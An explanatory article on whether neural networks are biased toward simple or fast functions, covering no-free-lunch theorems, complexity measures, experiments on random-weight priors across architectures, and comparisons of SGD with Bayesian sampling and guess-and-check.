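# Do neural networks favour simple or fast functions? Evidence from learning theory and experiments

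## What would it mean for a network to prefer simple or fast functions?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Many networks have far more weights than training examples, and a huge number of weight settings fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Even so, training tends to find a setting that also works on new data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the same training data. Researchers have long argued that neural networks are biased toward functions that are simple, or fast, meaning that they take little computation. Testing this claim requires definitions of "simple" and "fast", and the available definitions rank functions differently.

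### How a network learns

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant of its own, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A popular choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. One layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer produces the answer. The number of layers, their widths, the pattern of connections and the nonlinear function make up the architecture, which stays the same during training.

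The loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. A step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to every weight, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which reduces the computation per step but makes the path noisy. The loss depends only on the training examples and does not measure the network's behaviour on any other input.

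### The overfitting puzzle

According to classical statistics, a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit the noise in its examples and then predict badly, which statisticians call overfitting. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised neural networks don't overfit. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still no consensus on the answer.

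A Boolean function of seven variables takes seven bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a table of 128 output bits describes the function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such tables. If a learner sees the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs, the other 64 outputs remain open, so 2^64 functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the examples perfectly. On any input outside the training set, exactly half of these functions return 1 and half return 0. A learner that picks among them with no preference therefore has a 50% chance of being right on each of the remaining 64 inputs.

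Mingard and colleagues trained networks with ten layers of 40 neurons on this task. Such a network has more than 10,000 weights for 64 examples, and it can represent every one of the 2^128 functions. The trained networks predicted the unseen outputs better than chance when the target function had a highly compressible table, but did poorly when the target was very complex. The functions they learned therefore came from a small, favourable part of the 2^64 that fit the examples.

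### What the no-free-lunch theorems forbid

The coin-tossing result is one of the no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version by counting alone. If a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the training data. At any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output. No prediction method can tell these functions apart, because they all produce the same training data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote two better-known forms. In one, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all two-way classification problems, weighted equally. In the other, every learner has some task on which it probably does badly while a different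 learner does perfectly.

Restricting the learner to a small family of functions does not get around this. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, predicts 0 for 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the same points and predicts 9. The first function belongs to the family of straight lines, and the second to the family of cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Each family has 361 members, few enough to limit overfitting, so their sizes give no reason to choose one over the other. Past experience cannot give one either, because predicting what kind of problem comes next is itself a learning problem, to which the same theorem applies.

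None of this shows that learning must fail in practice. The averages weight every function equally, and David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, regards that weighting as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) argues that a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. Goldblum and colleagues argue that those problems make up a tiny part of the space of possible problems. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. Yet when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors, they greatly compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried.

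An explanation needs separate evidence that real data are simple and that networks favour simple functions. Wolpert points out that a non-uniform world alone gives no reason to use one algorithm over another; someone also has to show that the algorithm's bias matches the world. Researchers disagree about whether one preference could work for every problem. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a bias toward short programs as the only known answer, while Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that any learner's assumptions suit some circumstances and fail in others.

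### Functions, algorithms and weights

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, such as the 128-bit table above. An algorithm is a procedure for producing those outputs, and many algorithms can compute the same function. The weights are the numbers that make a network carry out a particular algorithm. A preference among weights need not lead to a matching preference among functions or algorithms.

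The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes, and a great many settings give the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue the reasons in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A network with ten hidden layers of 40 neurons has (40!)^10 such reorderings, or about 10^479. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out also leaves the function unchanged. Some functions may have a larger share of the weight settings than others, and randomly chosen weights are more likely to produce those functions.

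Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, the arithmetic of a clock face with 59 hours. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around a circle. Some then added the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Others averaged the two points and worked out which slice of the disc the midpoint fell in, which requires only absolute values, and ReLU neurons compute those easily. With the second method, the network's confidence in the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle, because the midpoint of two nearly opposite points lies close to the centre, where the slices meet.

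The architecture helped determine which method a network used. A standard transformer, whose attention component can multiply signals from different inputs, used the clock method, and a version with constant attention used the slices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both methods as versions of one more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several pieces of partial information about it. Whether the networks learned one algorithm or two therefore depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms, and anyone who claims that networks prefer fast algorithms has to specify this.

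### Four measures

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. We treat a Boolean function of n inputs as a string of 2^n bits, its table of outputs, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) do in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, so a program for the function is one that prints the table. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines' languages. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for a 128-bit table it can be much larger than K itself. K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every string, so experimenters use stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how well a compression algorithm shortens the string.

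K takes no account of time. A very short program may run for a million years before it answers, to take the example in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010). Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, charges for both resources. It is the smallest value, over all programs that print the string, of the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time:

Kt(x) = min (program length + log₂ running time).

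In Levin complexity, Kt, one extra bit of program length adds as much as doubling the running time. Kt uses the logarithm of the running time because the total then reflects how long a blind search takes to find the program. If the search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length ℓ about 2^−ℓ of the total time, a program that needs t steps finishes after about 2^ℓ × t steps overall. The logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) illustrates this with prime numbers. If some n-bit prime has Levin complexity λ, a search of this kind finds an n-bit prime in roughly 2^λ steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable, though computing it may take exponential time.

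Circuits offer another pair of measures, size and depth. A Boolean circuit consists of gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT of one or two bits, and signals run from the inputs to the output without loops. Size is the number of gates, and so the total number of operations. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and so the number of steps that have to happen one after another, even if gates at the same level work simultaneously. In a threshold circuit, each gate instead compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Goldberg and colleagues describe threshold circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

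Any claim about simplicity depends heavily on the measure used. Ebtekar and colleagues note that every probability distribution over functions amounts to a simplicity bias in some description language, because one can always give the likelier functions shorter names. The claim that networks prefer simple functions is therefore meaningful only once someone has specified a measure, preferably before looking at which functions the networks prefer.

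### A constant, parity and a random table

A truth table for 20 inputs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 bits, long enough for the measures to differ clearly. The gate counts below do not include inversions of a gate's inputs or output.

The constant function returns 0 whatever the input. A tiny program prints its table, and one gate computes it.

Parity returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Its truth table for twenty inputs looks irregular, but a short program can print it by starting with 0 and then, twenty times, appending a copy of the table so far with every bit flipped. The parity of two bits takes three gates, so a tree of 19 such blocks computes the parity of twenty bits with 57 gates. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) reviews a theorem of Schnorr's that each additional input requires at least three more gates, so no smaller circuit exists.

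A coin toss sets each of the random table's 1,048,576 entries. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the table can print it. The table almost certainly needs a large circuit too. *Separating Circuits* (2021) presents two classical results, Claude Shannon's proof that almost every function of n inputs needs about 2^n/n gates and Oleg Lupanov's construction showing that no function needs much more. For twenty inputs, that is roughly 50,000 gates. A circuit for the table can still be shallow. It can compare the input with every table entry that holds a 1, which takes five levels, and combine the results in at most twenty more. This design uses around ten million gates.

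| Function of 20 inputs | Program length K | Levin's Kt | Circuit size | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | very short | K plus about 20 | 1 gate | 1 |
| Parity | short | K plus a little over 20 | 57 gates | at most 10 |
| Random table | about 1,048,576 bits | K plus about 20 | about 50,000 gates | at most 25, with more gates |

The figure of 20 in the Kt column is the time needed merely to write out a table of 2^20 bits.

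Parity is close to the constant function on all four measures, but at the opposite extreme on some others. Flipping any single input bit flips its output, so its sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change the output, is 20, the highest possible value. The random table's sensitivity is only about 10. The number of gates needed to compute parity also depends on the kind of gate. In a circuit with a fixed number of levels, built from AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs, that number grows faster than any polynomial in n. With threshold gates, a two-level circuit can compute the parity of twenty inputs using 21 gates. Twenty of them test whether at least 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 of the inputs are 1, and the last alternately adds and subtracts their outputs.

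### When short and fast disagree

As *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) observes, the program "print x", with the whole string x written out inside it, is long but quick. The shortest program for the same string may be very slow, and the difference in speed can be arbitrarily large. Consider the first table of 1,048,576 bits, in alphabetical order, whose Kt exceeds one million. Such a table exists because there are fewer short programs than tables. Since Kt is computable, a short program can find this table by checking candidates one after another, so the table's K is small. But because its Kt exceeds one million, a 1,000-bit program that finds it would have to run for at least 2^999,000 steps, while a lookup table returns any entry at once.

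A learner with a simplicity bias measured by K would favour the searching program's function over a typical random table. A learner with a speed bias, an inductive bias toward functions or algorithms that need little computation, would not share that preference. Kt combines program length and running time in one particular way. Theorists have also proposed a speed prior, a probability distribution that gives less weight to slow programs as well as long ones.

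A function with a short description may have no small circuit, because a program can loop, reusing a few instructions any number of times, whereas each gate in a circuit works only once per input. Any function with a small circuit does have a fairly short description, since writing down a circuit of S gates takes at most on the order of S log S bits. An ordinary feed-forward network resembles a circuit in that it performs the same amount of arithmetic on every input. A looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, comes closer to a program.

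### Architecture, optimiser and data

If trained networks favour functions of low complexity on some stated measure, the cause could be the architecture, the optimiser (SGD or a variant) or the data. Mingard and colleagues separate these using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given evidence, and assign the probabilities to functions instead of weights.

The function prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f, before any training. It reflects the architecture and the way of drawing the weights, and experimenters can estimate it by drawing weights many times over. The likelihood P(S|f) is the probability of the training labels S if f is the true function. With noise-free labels it equals 1 when f matches every label and 0 when f misses any. The posterior P(f|S) is the probability of f once the labels are in:

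P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S).

Because the likelihood is 1 or 0, the rule gives probability 0 to every function that misses a label and divides the prior probabilities of the rest by P(S) so that they add up to 1. P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit, which is also the chance that randomly drawn weights fit the whole training set. The division keeps the ratios between these functions the same, so one that is a trillion times more likely than another under the prior is still a trillion times more likely after the update. With a flat prior, each of the 2^128 seven-input functions starts with probability 2^−128 and each of the 2^64 that fit ends with probability 2^−64, which reproduces the coin-tossing learner.

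A prior can mildly favour every simple function over every complex one and still place most of its total probability on complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. To offset that growth, the probability of each function, P(f), has to fall by about half for each extra bit.

Guess and check, which draws weights at random until a draw fits the training data, samples functions from the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent finds weights differently, so it is not guaranteed to follow that posterior. Mingard and colleagues define a separate distribution for it, the probability that SGD, started from random weights, has arrived at f when it first fits every training example. Where this distribution matches the posterior, the architecture already accounts for the bias, and guess and check would generalise as well as SGD, though it would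 take impractically long. Any mismatch measures what the optimiser contributes. The data affect the posterior through the likelihood, and they also determine whether the bias is useful, since a steep preference for compressible tables helps with parity's table but not with the random one. Experimenters can change one ingredient while holding the others fixed, for instance by swapping the nonlinear function in the neurons, replacing SGD with guess and check, or shuffling the labels.

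## Are networks with random weights already biased toward simple functions?

Experimenters can measure the function prior P(f) before any training by drawing random weights millions of times and counting how often each function appears. A theorem about random programs suggests that the common functions should have short descriptions. This is true of small ReLU networks, but not of some other designs.

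### The coding-theorem argument

Suppose a universal machine runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. If every program marks its own end, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. A string x whose shortest program has K(x) bits therefore appears with probability at least 2^−K(x). By Levin's coding theorem, the true probability is at most a constant factor larger than this bound, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halves a string's probability.

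A neural network is not a universal machine, and random weights are not a random program. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version of the theorem for any fixed procedure, or map, that turns inputs into outputs. For a neural network the relevant map is the parameter-function map, with weight settings as inputs and functions as outputs. If a computer stores the weights to finite precision, the derivation goes like this:

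1. Write a program that contains the map and the size of its input space. The program can run the map on every possible input and list each output x with its probability P(x). The list may be astronomically long, but the program that makes it is short.
2. Give the likelier outputs shorter codewords. A standard code assigns x a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so an output with probability 1/1,024 gets 11 bits.
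3. The program and the codeword together identify x. K(x) is therefore at most the length of the map's description plus about −log₂ P(x).
4. If the map's description is much shorter than K(x), ignore it. Rearranging gives a P(x) of at most about 2^−K(x).

In practice, Dingle and colleagues replace K with a stand-in such as LZ complexity and absorb the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b, which depend on the map but not on the function:

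P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

They estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity among them, and set b to zero unless data support another value.

The bound comes with five conditions. The map must be simple, as step 4 requires, and nonlinear. It must have many outputs, and many more inputs than outputs so that probabilities can vary. It also must not produce many pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a compression algorithm. Even with these conditions, researchers still can't say exactly which systems will show the bias, according to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022).

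Dingle and colleagues found the predicted pattern in RNA folding, a model of the body's daily rhythm, a financial trading model and a model of plant growth. They also built a map that breaks the first condition. It multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, then applies a threshold to each result. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. The matrix contains 1,024 random bits, too many to ignore when each output has only 32. When they built the matrix by shifting one simple row, the bias toward simple outputs returned. A network layer with frozen random weights resembles the random matrix. But in the parameter-function map, the weights are the input, and only the wiring is fixed, which a few lines of code can describe.

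The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) traces outputs with probabilities far below the limit to unusually simple inputs. The bound also doesn't show that any bias exists. A map that gave each of the 2^128 functions of seven bits the same probability, 2^−128, would satisfy it, because no 128-bit table has a K much above 128. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the argument gives the direction of a bias if there is one. Experiments or a separate proof are needed to show whether networks have one.

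### Counting the functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the bound to neural networks and counted how often random weights produced each function. Their network had seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output. They sampled as many as ten billion weight settings and recorded the function each one produced as a 128-bit table.

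The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. The fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, compared with about 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. Most of the curve's range of roughly 39 orders of magnitude is extrapolated, because ten billion samples are too few to measure the frequency of functions much rarer than one in ten billion. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

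All the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity. The version used here counts the distinct patterns that a Lempel-Ziv compressor finds in the table, averages the counts from reading it forwards and backwards, and multiplies the average by log₂ 128 = 7. A constant table scores 7 by definition. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the function and with two measures related to sensitivity, although the measures disagreed about some functions. In a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer image network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 photographs. The more probable labellings again had lower complexity, measured here by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the images.

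This evidence is correlational. The prior favours functions with low LZ complexity and trained networks generalise well, but some other property of networks might be the cause. Testing this means weakening the bias and seeing whether generalisation suffers, which is hard with ReLU networks because they keep their bias under almost any choice of random weights.

### Turning the bias down

Mingard and colleagues (2025) got around this by replacing the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The behaviour of a random tanh network depends on σ_w, the spread of the distribution its weights are drawn from. When σ_w is small, two slightly different inputs grow more alike as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. When σ_w is large, small differences grow from layer to layer until near-identical inputs give unrelated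 outputs, which is the chaotic regime. An infinitely deep network switches between the two at σ_w = 1. With ten layers the change is gradual, and in a reply printed in the journal's *Peer Review File*, they say the prior first changes appreciably at about σ_w = 1.5.

For the network of ten 40-neuron layers, the experimenters drew 10^8 weight settings at each of several values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network. As σ_w rose, a function's probability P(f) fell less steeply with its LZ complexity. The networks at σ_w = 8 generalised badly, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, by the experimenters' estimate.

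The preference was still too weak to offset the doubling in the number of functions with each extra bit of complexity. If there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and each has a probability proportional to 2^−αK, where α sets the strength of the bias, then the probability that a random network computes one of them is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^−αK = 2^((1−α)K).

At α = 1 the two factors cancel exactly, and a random network is as likely to compute a function of 20 bits of complexity as one of 120 bits. Slightly weaker biases give very different results:

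| α | One function of 20 bits, compared with one of 120 bits | All functions of 20 bits, compared with all of 120 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | equally likely | 2^100 times less likely |
| 0.5 | 2^50 times likelier | 2^50 times less likely |
| 0.9 | 2^90 times likelier | about 1,000 times less likely |
| 1 | 2^100 times likelier | equally likely |
| 1.1 | 2^110 times likelier | about 1,000 times likelier |

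The measured P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and heavily tilted toward complex functions at σ_w = 8. Being 10^25 times likelier than the average function is not enough to make even the simplest functions common. The average function has a probability of only 3 × 10^−39, so the simplest would still come up only about three times in 10^14 draws. In a ReLU network, the most likely function is more than 10^36 times likelier than average. Too strong a bias, with α well above 1, would make complex functions hard to learn even when they are needed to fit the data, but Mingard and colleagues could not raise α far above 1 in their networks.

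### What happens to the test error

A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, this probability is about 1 in 850 for a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, and 1 in 2^64 for one that is wrong on half of them. When P(K) is flat, the functions that fit are therefore mostly close to the target. When P(K) is vastly higher for complex functions, so many of them fit the examples by chance that together they are much more probable than the target.

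Mingard and colleagues trained networks on half of each target function's table, using 1,000 random starts per target. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks most often learned functions more complex than the target. The gap in errors narrowed as the targets grew more complex.

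They then multiplied the measured P(K) by the survival odds of the most accurate functions they could find at each complexity. For both kinds of network, the product closely predicted the complexities of the functions that SGD found, so SGD roughly follows the prior in this setting. Guess and check also depends on the prior, since it needs 1/P(S) draws on average to fit a training set S. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this number can be small when the target is simple.

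Another experiment capped the complexity of learned functions and discarded any that exceeded the cap. With 100 training examples, every learner did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the error of an unbiased learner climbed steadily, while the error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed because that network tended to produce simple functions anyway. In 10,000 runs, it never produced a function with an LZ complexity much above 70, whereas the σ_w = 8 network produced only functions with a complexity of about 70 or more.

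On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), raising σ_w or adding layers to a tanh network also raised the test error. For MNIST, the experimenters confirmed that a larger σ_w shifts the prior toward a higher critical sample ratio. They could not calculate the survival odds for images, so the evidence shows only that the trends agree.

The journal's referees disagreed about how much a seven-input network can show. One called the setting extremely unrealistic, proposed a title restricting the claim to networks of that size, and never changed position. The authors answered that physicists learned much about magnets from the Ising model, which is also drastically simplified. They also added a network with 128 inputs. It too learned simple functions and failed on complex ones, and with a slightly larger σ_w it learned neither. The larger network extends the result on test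 error but not the measurement of the prior, because a table with 2^128 entries is too large to write out.

Another referee raised a harder objection. Infinitely wide networks are mathematically equivalent to kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Existing theory already calculates the test error of such networks from how well the target matches the functions that the kernel favours. The authors replied, in the *Peer Review File*, that these calculations show whether a target and a network match but not why, and the referee recommended publication. The authors' own account explains why a network suits simple targets, but it assumes that real data are simple without explaining why.

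### Proofs for wide networks

The coding-theorem bound assumes a bias, but two groups have proved that one exists, for measures other than program length. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied how many bits of an input must be flipped to change its class when very wide ReLU networks with random weights sort strings of n bits into two classes. For a table that assigns classes at random, the nearest string in the other class is typically one flip away, and flipping bits at random changes the class after two flips on average. For a random network, the nearest such string is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away, and the number of random flips needed grows in proportion to n. In simulations with two hidden layers, it was about n/3. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, these formulas give about four well-chosen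 flips and about 260 random ones.

A rough calculation explains the proportionality. The network's output before the threshold typically has a size of, say, 1. Flipping one bit of the input moves the output by at most about 2/√n in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so h flips move it by about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 only when h is about n/4.

Flipping any input bit changes the parity, so by the theorem, a wide random network is exponentially unlikely to compute parity, even though a very short program can. De Palma and colleagues conclude that not every function with a compressible table is likely. They proved a bias toward low sensitivity, which overlaps with a bias toward low K but is not the same.

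Mingard and colleagues (2019) instead measure simplicity by entropy, which is low when a function gives the same answer to nearly all inputs and highest when it splits them evenly. Their main theorem covers the perceptron, a single neuron that returns 1 if the weighted sum of its n input bits is positive. If the neuron has no added constant and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, then the number of inputs on which it returns 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1.

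The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. With two binary inputs and weights of sizes 2 and 1, the sign patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give functions that return 1 on three, two, one and none of the four input combinations. The four patterns are equally likely, so each count has probability 1/4. The counts are also equally likely for any other number of inputs. With seven inputs, the function that always returns 0 has a probability of 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if a coin toss decided the output for each input combination. A second theorem shows that in infinitely wide networks each added ReLU layer lowers the average entropy further. As depth increases without limit, the probability of getting one of the two constant functions approaches 1.

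### Simple, or merely close to constant?

A table with very few 1s compresses well, so a network that tended to repeat one answer would also appear to favour low LZ complexity. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink solved a case in which this tendency is the entire effect. Each node in his machine computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all the nodes in the layer below. With two inputs and one intermediate layer, the machine has a 17% chance of always returning 1, whatever the inputs are, although this is only one of 16 possible functions. It has a 4% chance of copying a given input, and the same chance of returning 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

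In Fink's machine, a function's probability depends only on the number of 1s in its table, so with eight inputs, parity is exactly as likely as any particular random table with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Yet at moderate depths, the probability of non-constant functions falls almost exactly as 2^−I. Here I is the number of bits needed to specify the number of 1s in the table and then identify the table among all those with the same number. An exponential fall in probability with complexity is therefore weak evidence that a system is biased toward patterned functions.

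Neural networks show some preference for simple functions even among functions with the same number of 1s. Among perceptron functions that return 1 on exactly 64 of the 128 possible inputs, Mingard and colleagues found that the seven most common each copy one of the seven input bits. The effect was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, although the bias toward low entropy stayed the same. The sensitivity results also suggest a preference for simplicity. A wide two-layer network's answer changes once about a third of the input bits have been flipped at random, so the network is not almost constant. It splits its inputs into two substantial classes, and neighbouring strings rarely fall in different classes. It is less clear how much of the huge range of P(f) in the ten-layer networks comes from this preference and how much from the number of 1s.

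### Designs that favour complex functions

Most of these results involve the ReLU, and that choice matters. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a grid of points, which for two inputs gives a greyscale picture of its function. They scored the functions on LZ complexity, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate them, and average frequency, meaning how rapidly the waves that make up the function vary. The frequency score leaves out the constant part of the function, so a network does not get a low score merely because its output is nearly the same everywhere.

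ReLU networks scored low on all three measures, at any depth and with any size of weights. Scaling up all the weights and constants of a ReLU network stretches its output without changing the function's shape much. In networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped functions in their neurons, complexity rose steeply with depth and with larger weights. Residual connections and layer normalisation both lowered complexity. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which lets signals bypass the nonlinear steps, and layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer, which cancels the effect of large weights. Multiplying signals by one another raised complexity, even in ReLU networks. Changing a network's width had no effect on its complexity.

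Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strengths of waves of all frequencies. With random weights, it computes functions that look like static. Gradient descent can train it, but the trained network is practically useless on new data. They then repeated an earlier guess-and-check experiment using this design instead of an ordinary network, and the weights that fitted the training data no longer generalised.

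These results are consistent with the coding-theorem bound, which limits the probability of each complex function but not the combined probability of all of them. They do rule out the idea that all neural networks favour simple functions. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and normalisation became popular partly because engineers kept whatever worked on real data, which would partly explain why today's networks suit such data. Their evidence comes from simulations, mostly of small networks.

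Trained networks showed the same preference as random ones. In one task the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on their sum modulo 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller modulus, the label alternates more rapidly as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the version with modulus 10, but on the other two they could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped neurons learned all three versions when the experimenters multiplied the signal entering each neuron by a suitable constant. For the bell-shaped neurons, the best constant grew as the modulus shrank. Other networks failed whatever the constant, so the right overall level of complexity was not enough. Networks with similar complexity scores can still produce visibly different patterns, and none of the three measures captures that difference.

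## Does gradient descent add a preference of its own?

Networks of many designs already favour simple functions when their weights are random, so gradient descent may only need to find a fit. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) call this the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Under this hypothesis, weight settings that generalise well fill most of the volume of settings that fit the training data, so almost any way of finding a fit will probably find a good one. The more common view is that good fits are rare but gradient descent tends to reach them anyway.

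Both sides accept that bad fits exist but disagree about how hard they are to avoid. Chiang and colleagues report that a small image network can classify every training example correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one image network with 11 gradient methods and two other methods, and every version generalised far better than a linear model. This was an early hint that good generalisation doesn't depend on the particular training method, but all 13 methods improve the weights step by step, so they could still share a preference.

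Volume also can't be the whole explanation, since a bias helps only if it suits the data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. If simple functions occupy more volume and the true labels follow a simple rule, the fits that generalise well will occupy more volume too.

### Guessing weights until they fit

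Guess and check removes the optimiser from the experiment by drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data. No draw makes use of earlier ones, so the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. Labelling images by coin toss would take about 65,000 tries to fit 16 examples from two classes, and about four billion to fit 32. With ten classes, 30 examples would take 10^30 tries. A network's bias can raise the odds of a fit if it suits the labels, but it can also lower them, because many random networks give every input the same answer. Most experiments have stopped at around 32 examples and two classes.

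### SGD compared with a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used an approximation to avoid the computation that guess and check requires. An infinitely wide network with random weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that a computer can update on training labels without guessing. They used the Gaussian process to estimate how often guess and check would produce each function, and compared these estimates with how often SGD produced it.

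In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. The experimenters identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, possibilities. They trained the network a million times with SGD and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process. Under both methods, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The probabilities the two methods gave a function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

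Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, and on pictures of clothing and film reviews. Changing the optimiser or batch size shifted the probabilities slightly. They conclude that, to a first approximation, SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler, and that most of the inductive bias is present before training.

The agreement is less remarkable than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying 100 probabilities, one per image, gives a good estimate of a function's probability. Much of the agreement about functions is therefore agreement about which images are hard. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) object that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks.

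### A dispute over sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check directly on a version of LeNet, a small network that scans an image with movable filters, with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and used 2 to 32 training images from two classes. They rescaled the weights so that large weights could not lower the training loss artificially, then sorted the networks by that loss. Among networks with similar losses, the guessed ones were about as accurate on test images as those trained by SGD.

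In their slides, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without sorting networks by loss, because guess and check mostly finds fits with higher losses. This matters because reaching low-loss fits is part of what an optimiser contributes, and comparing only networks with equal losses removes that contribution. For larger training sets and more classes, they switched to other searches that use no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. These also generalised about as well as SGD, but they say this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, since such searches may have preferences of their own.

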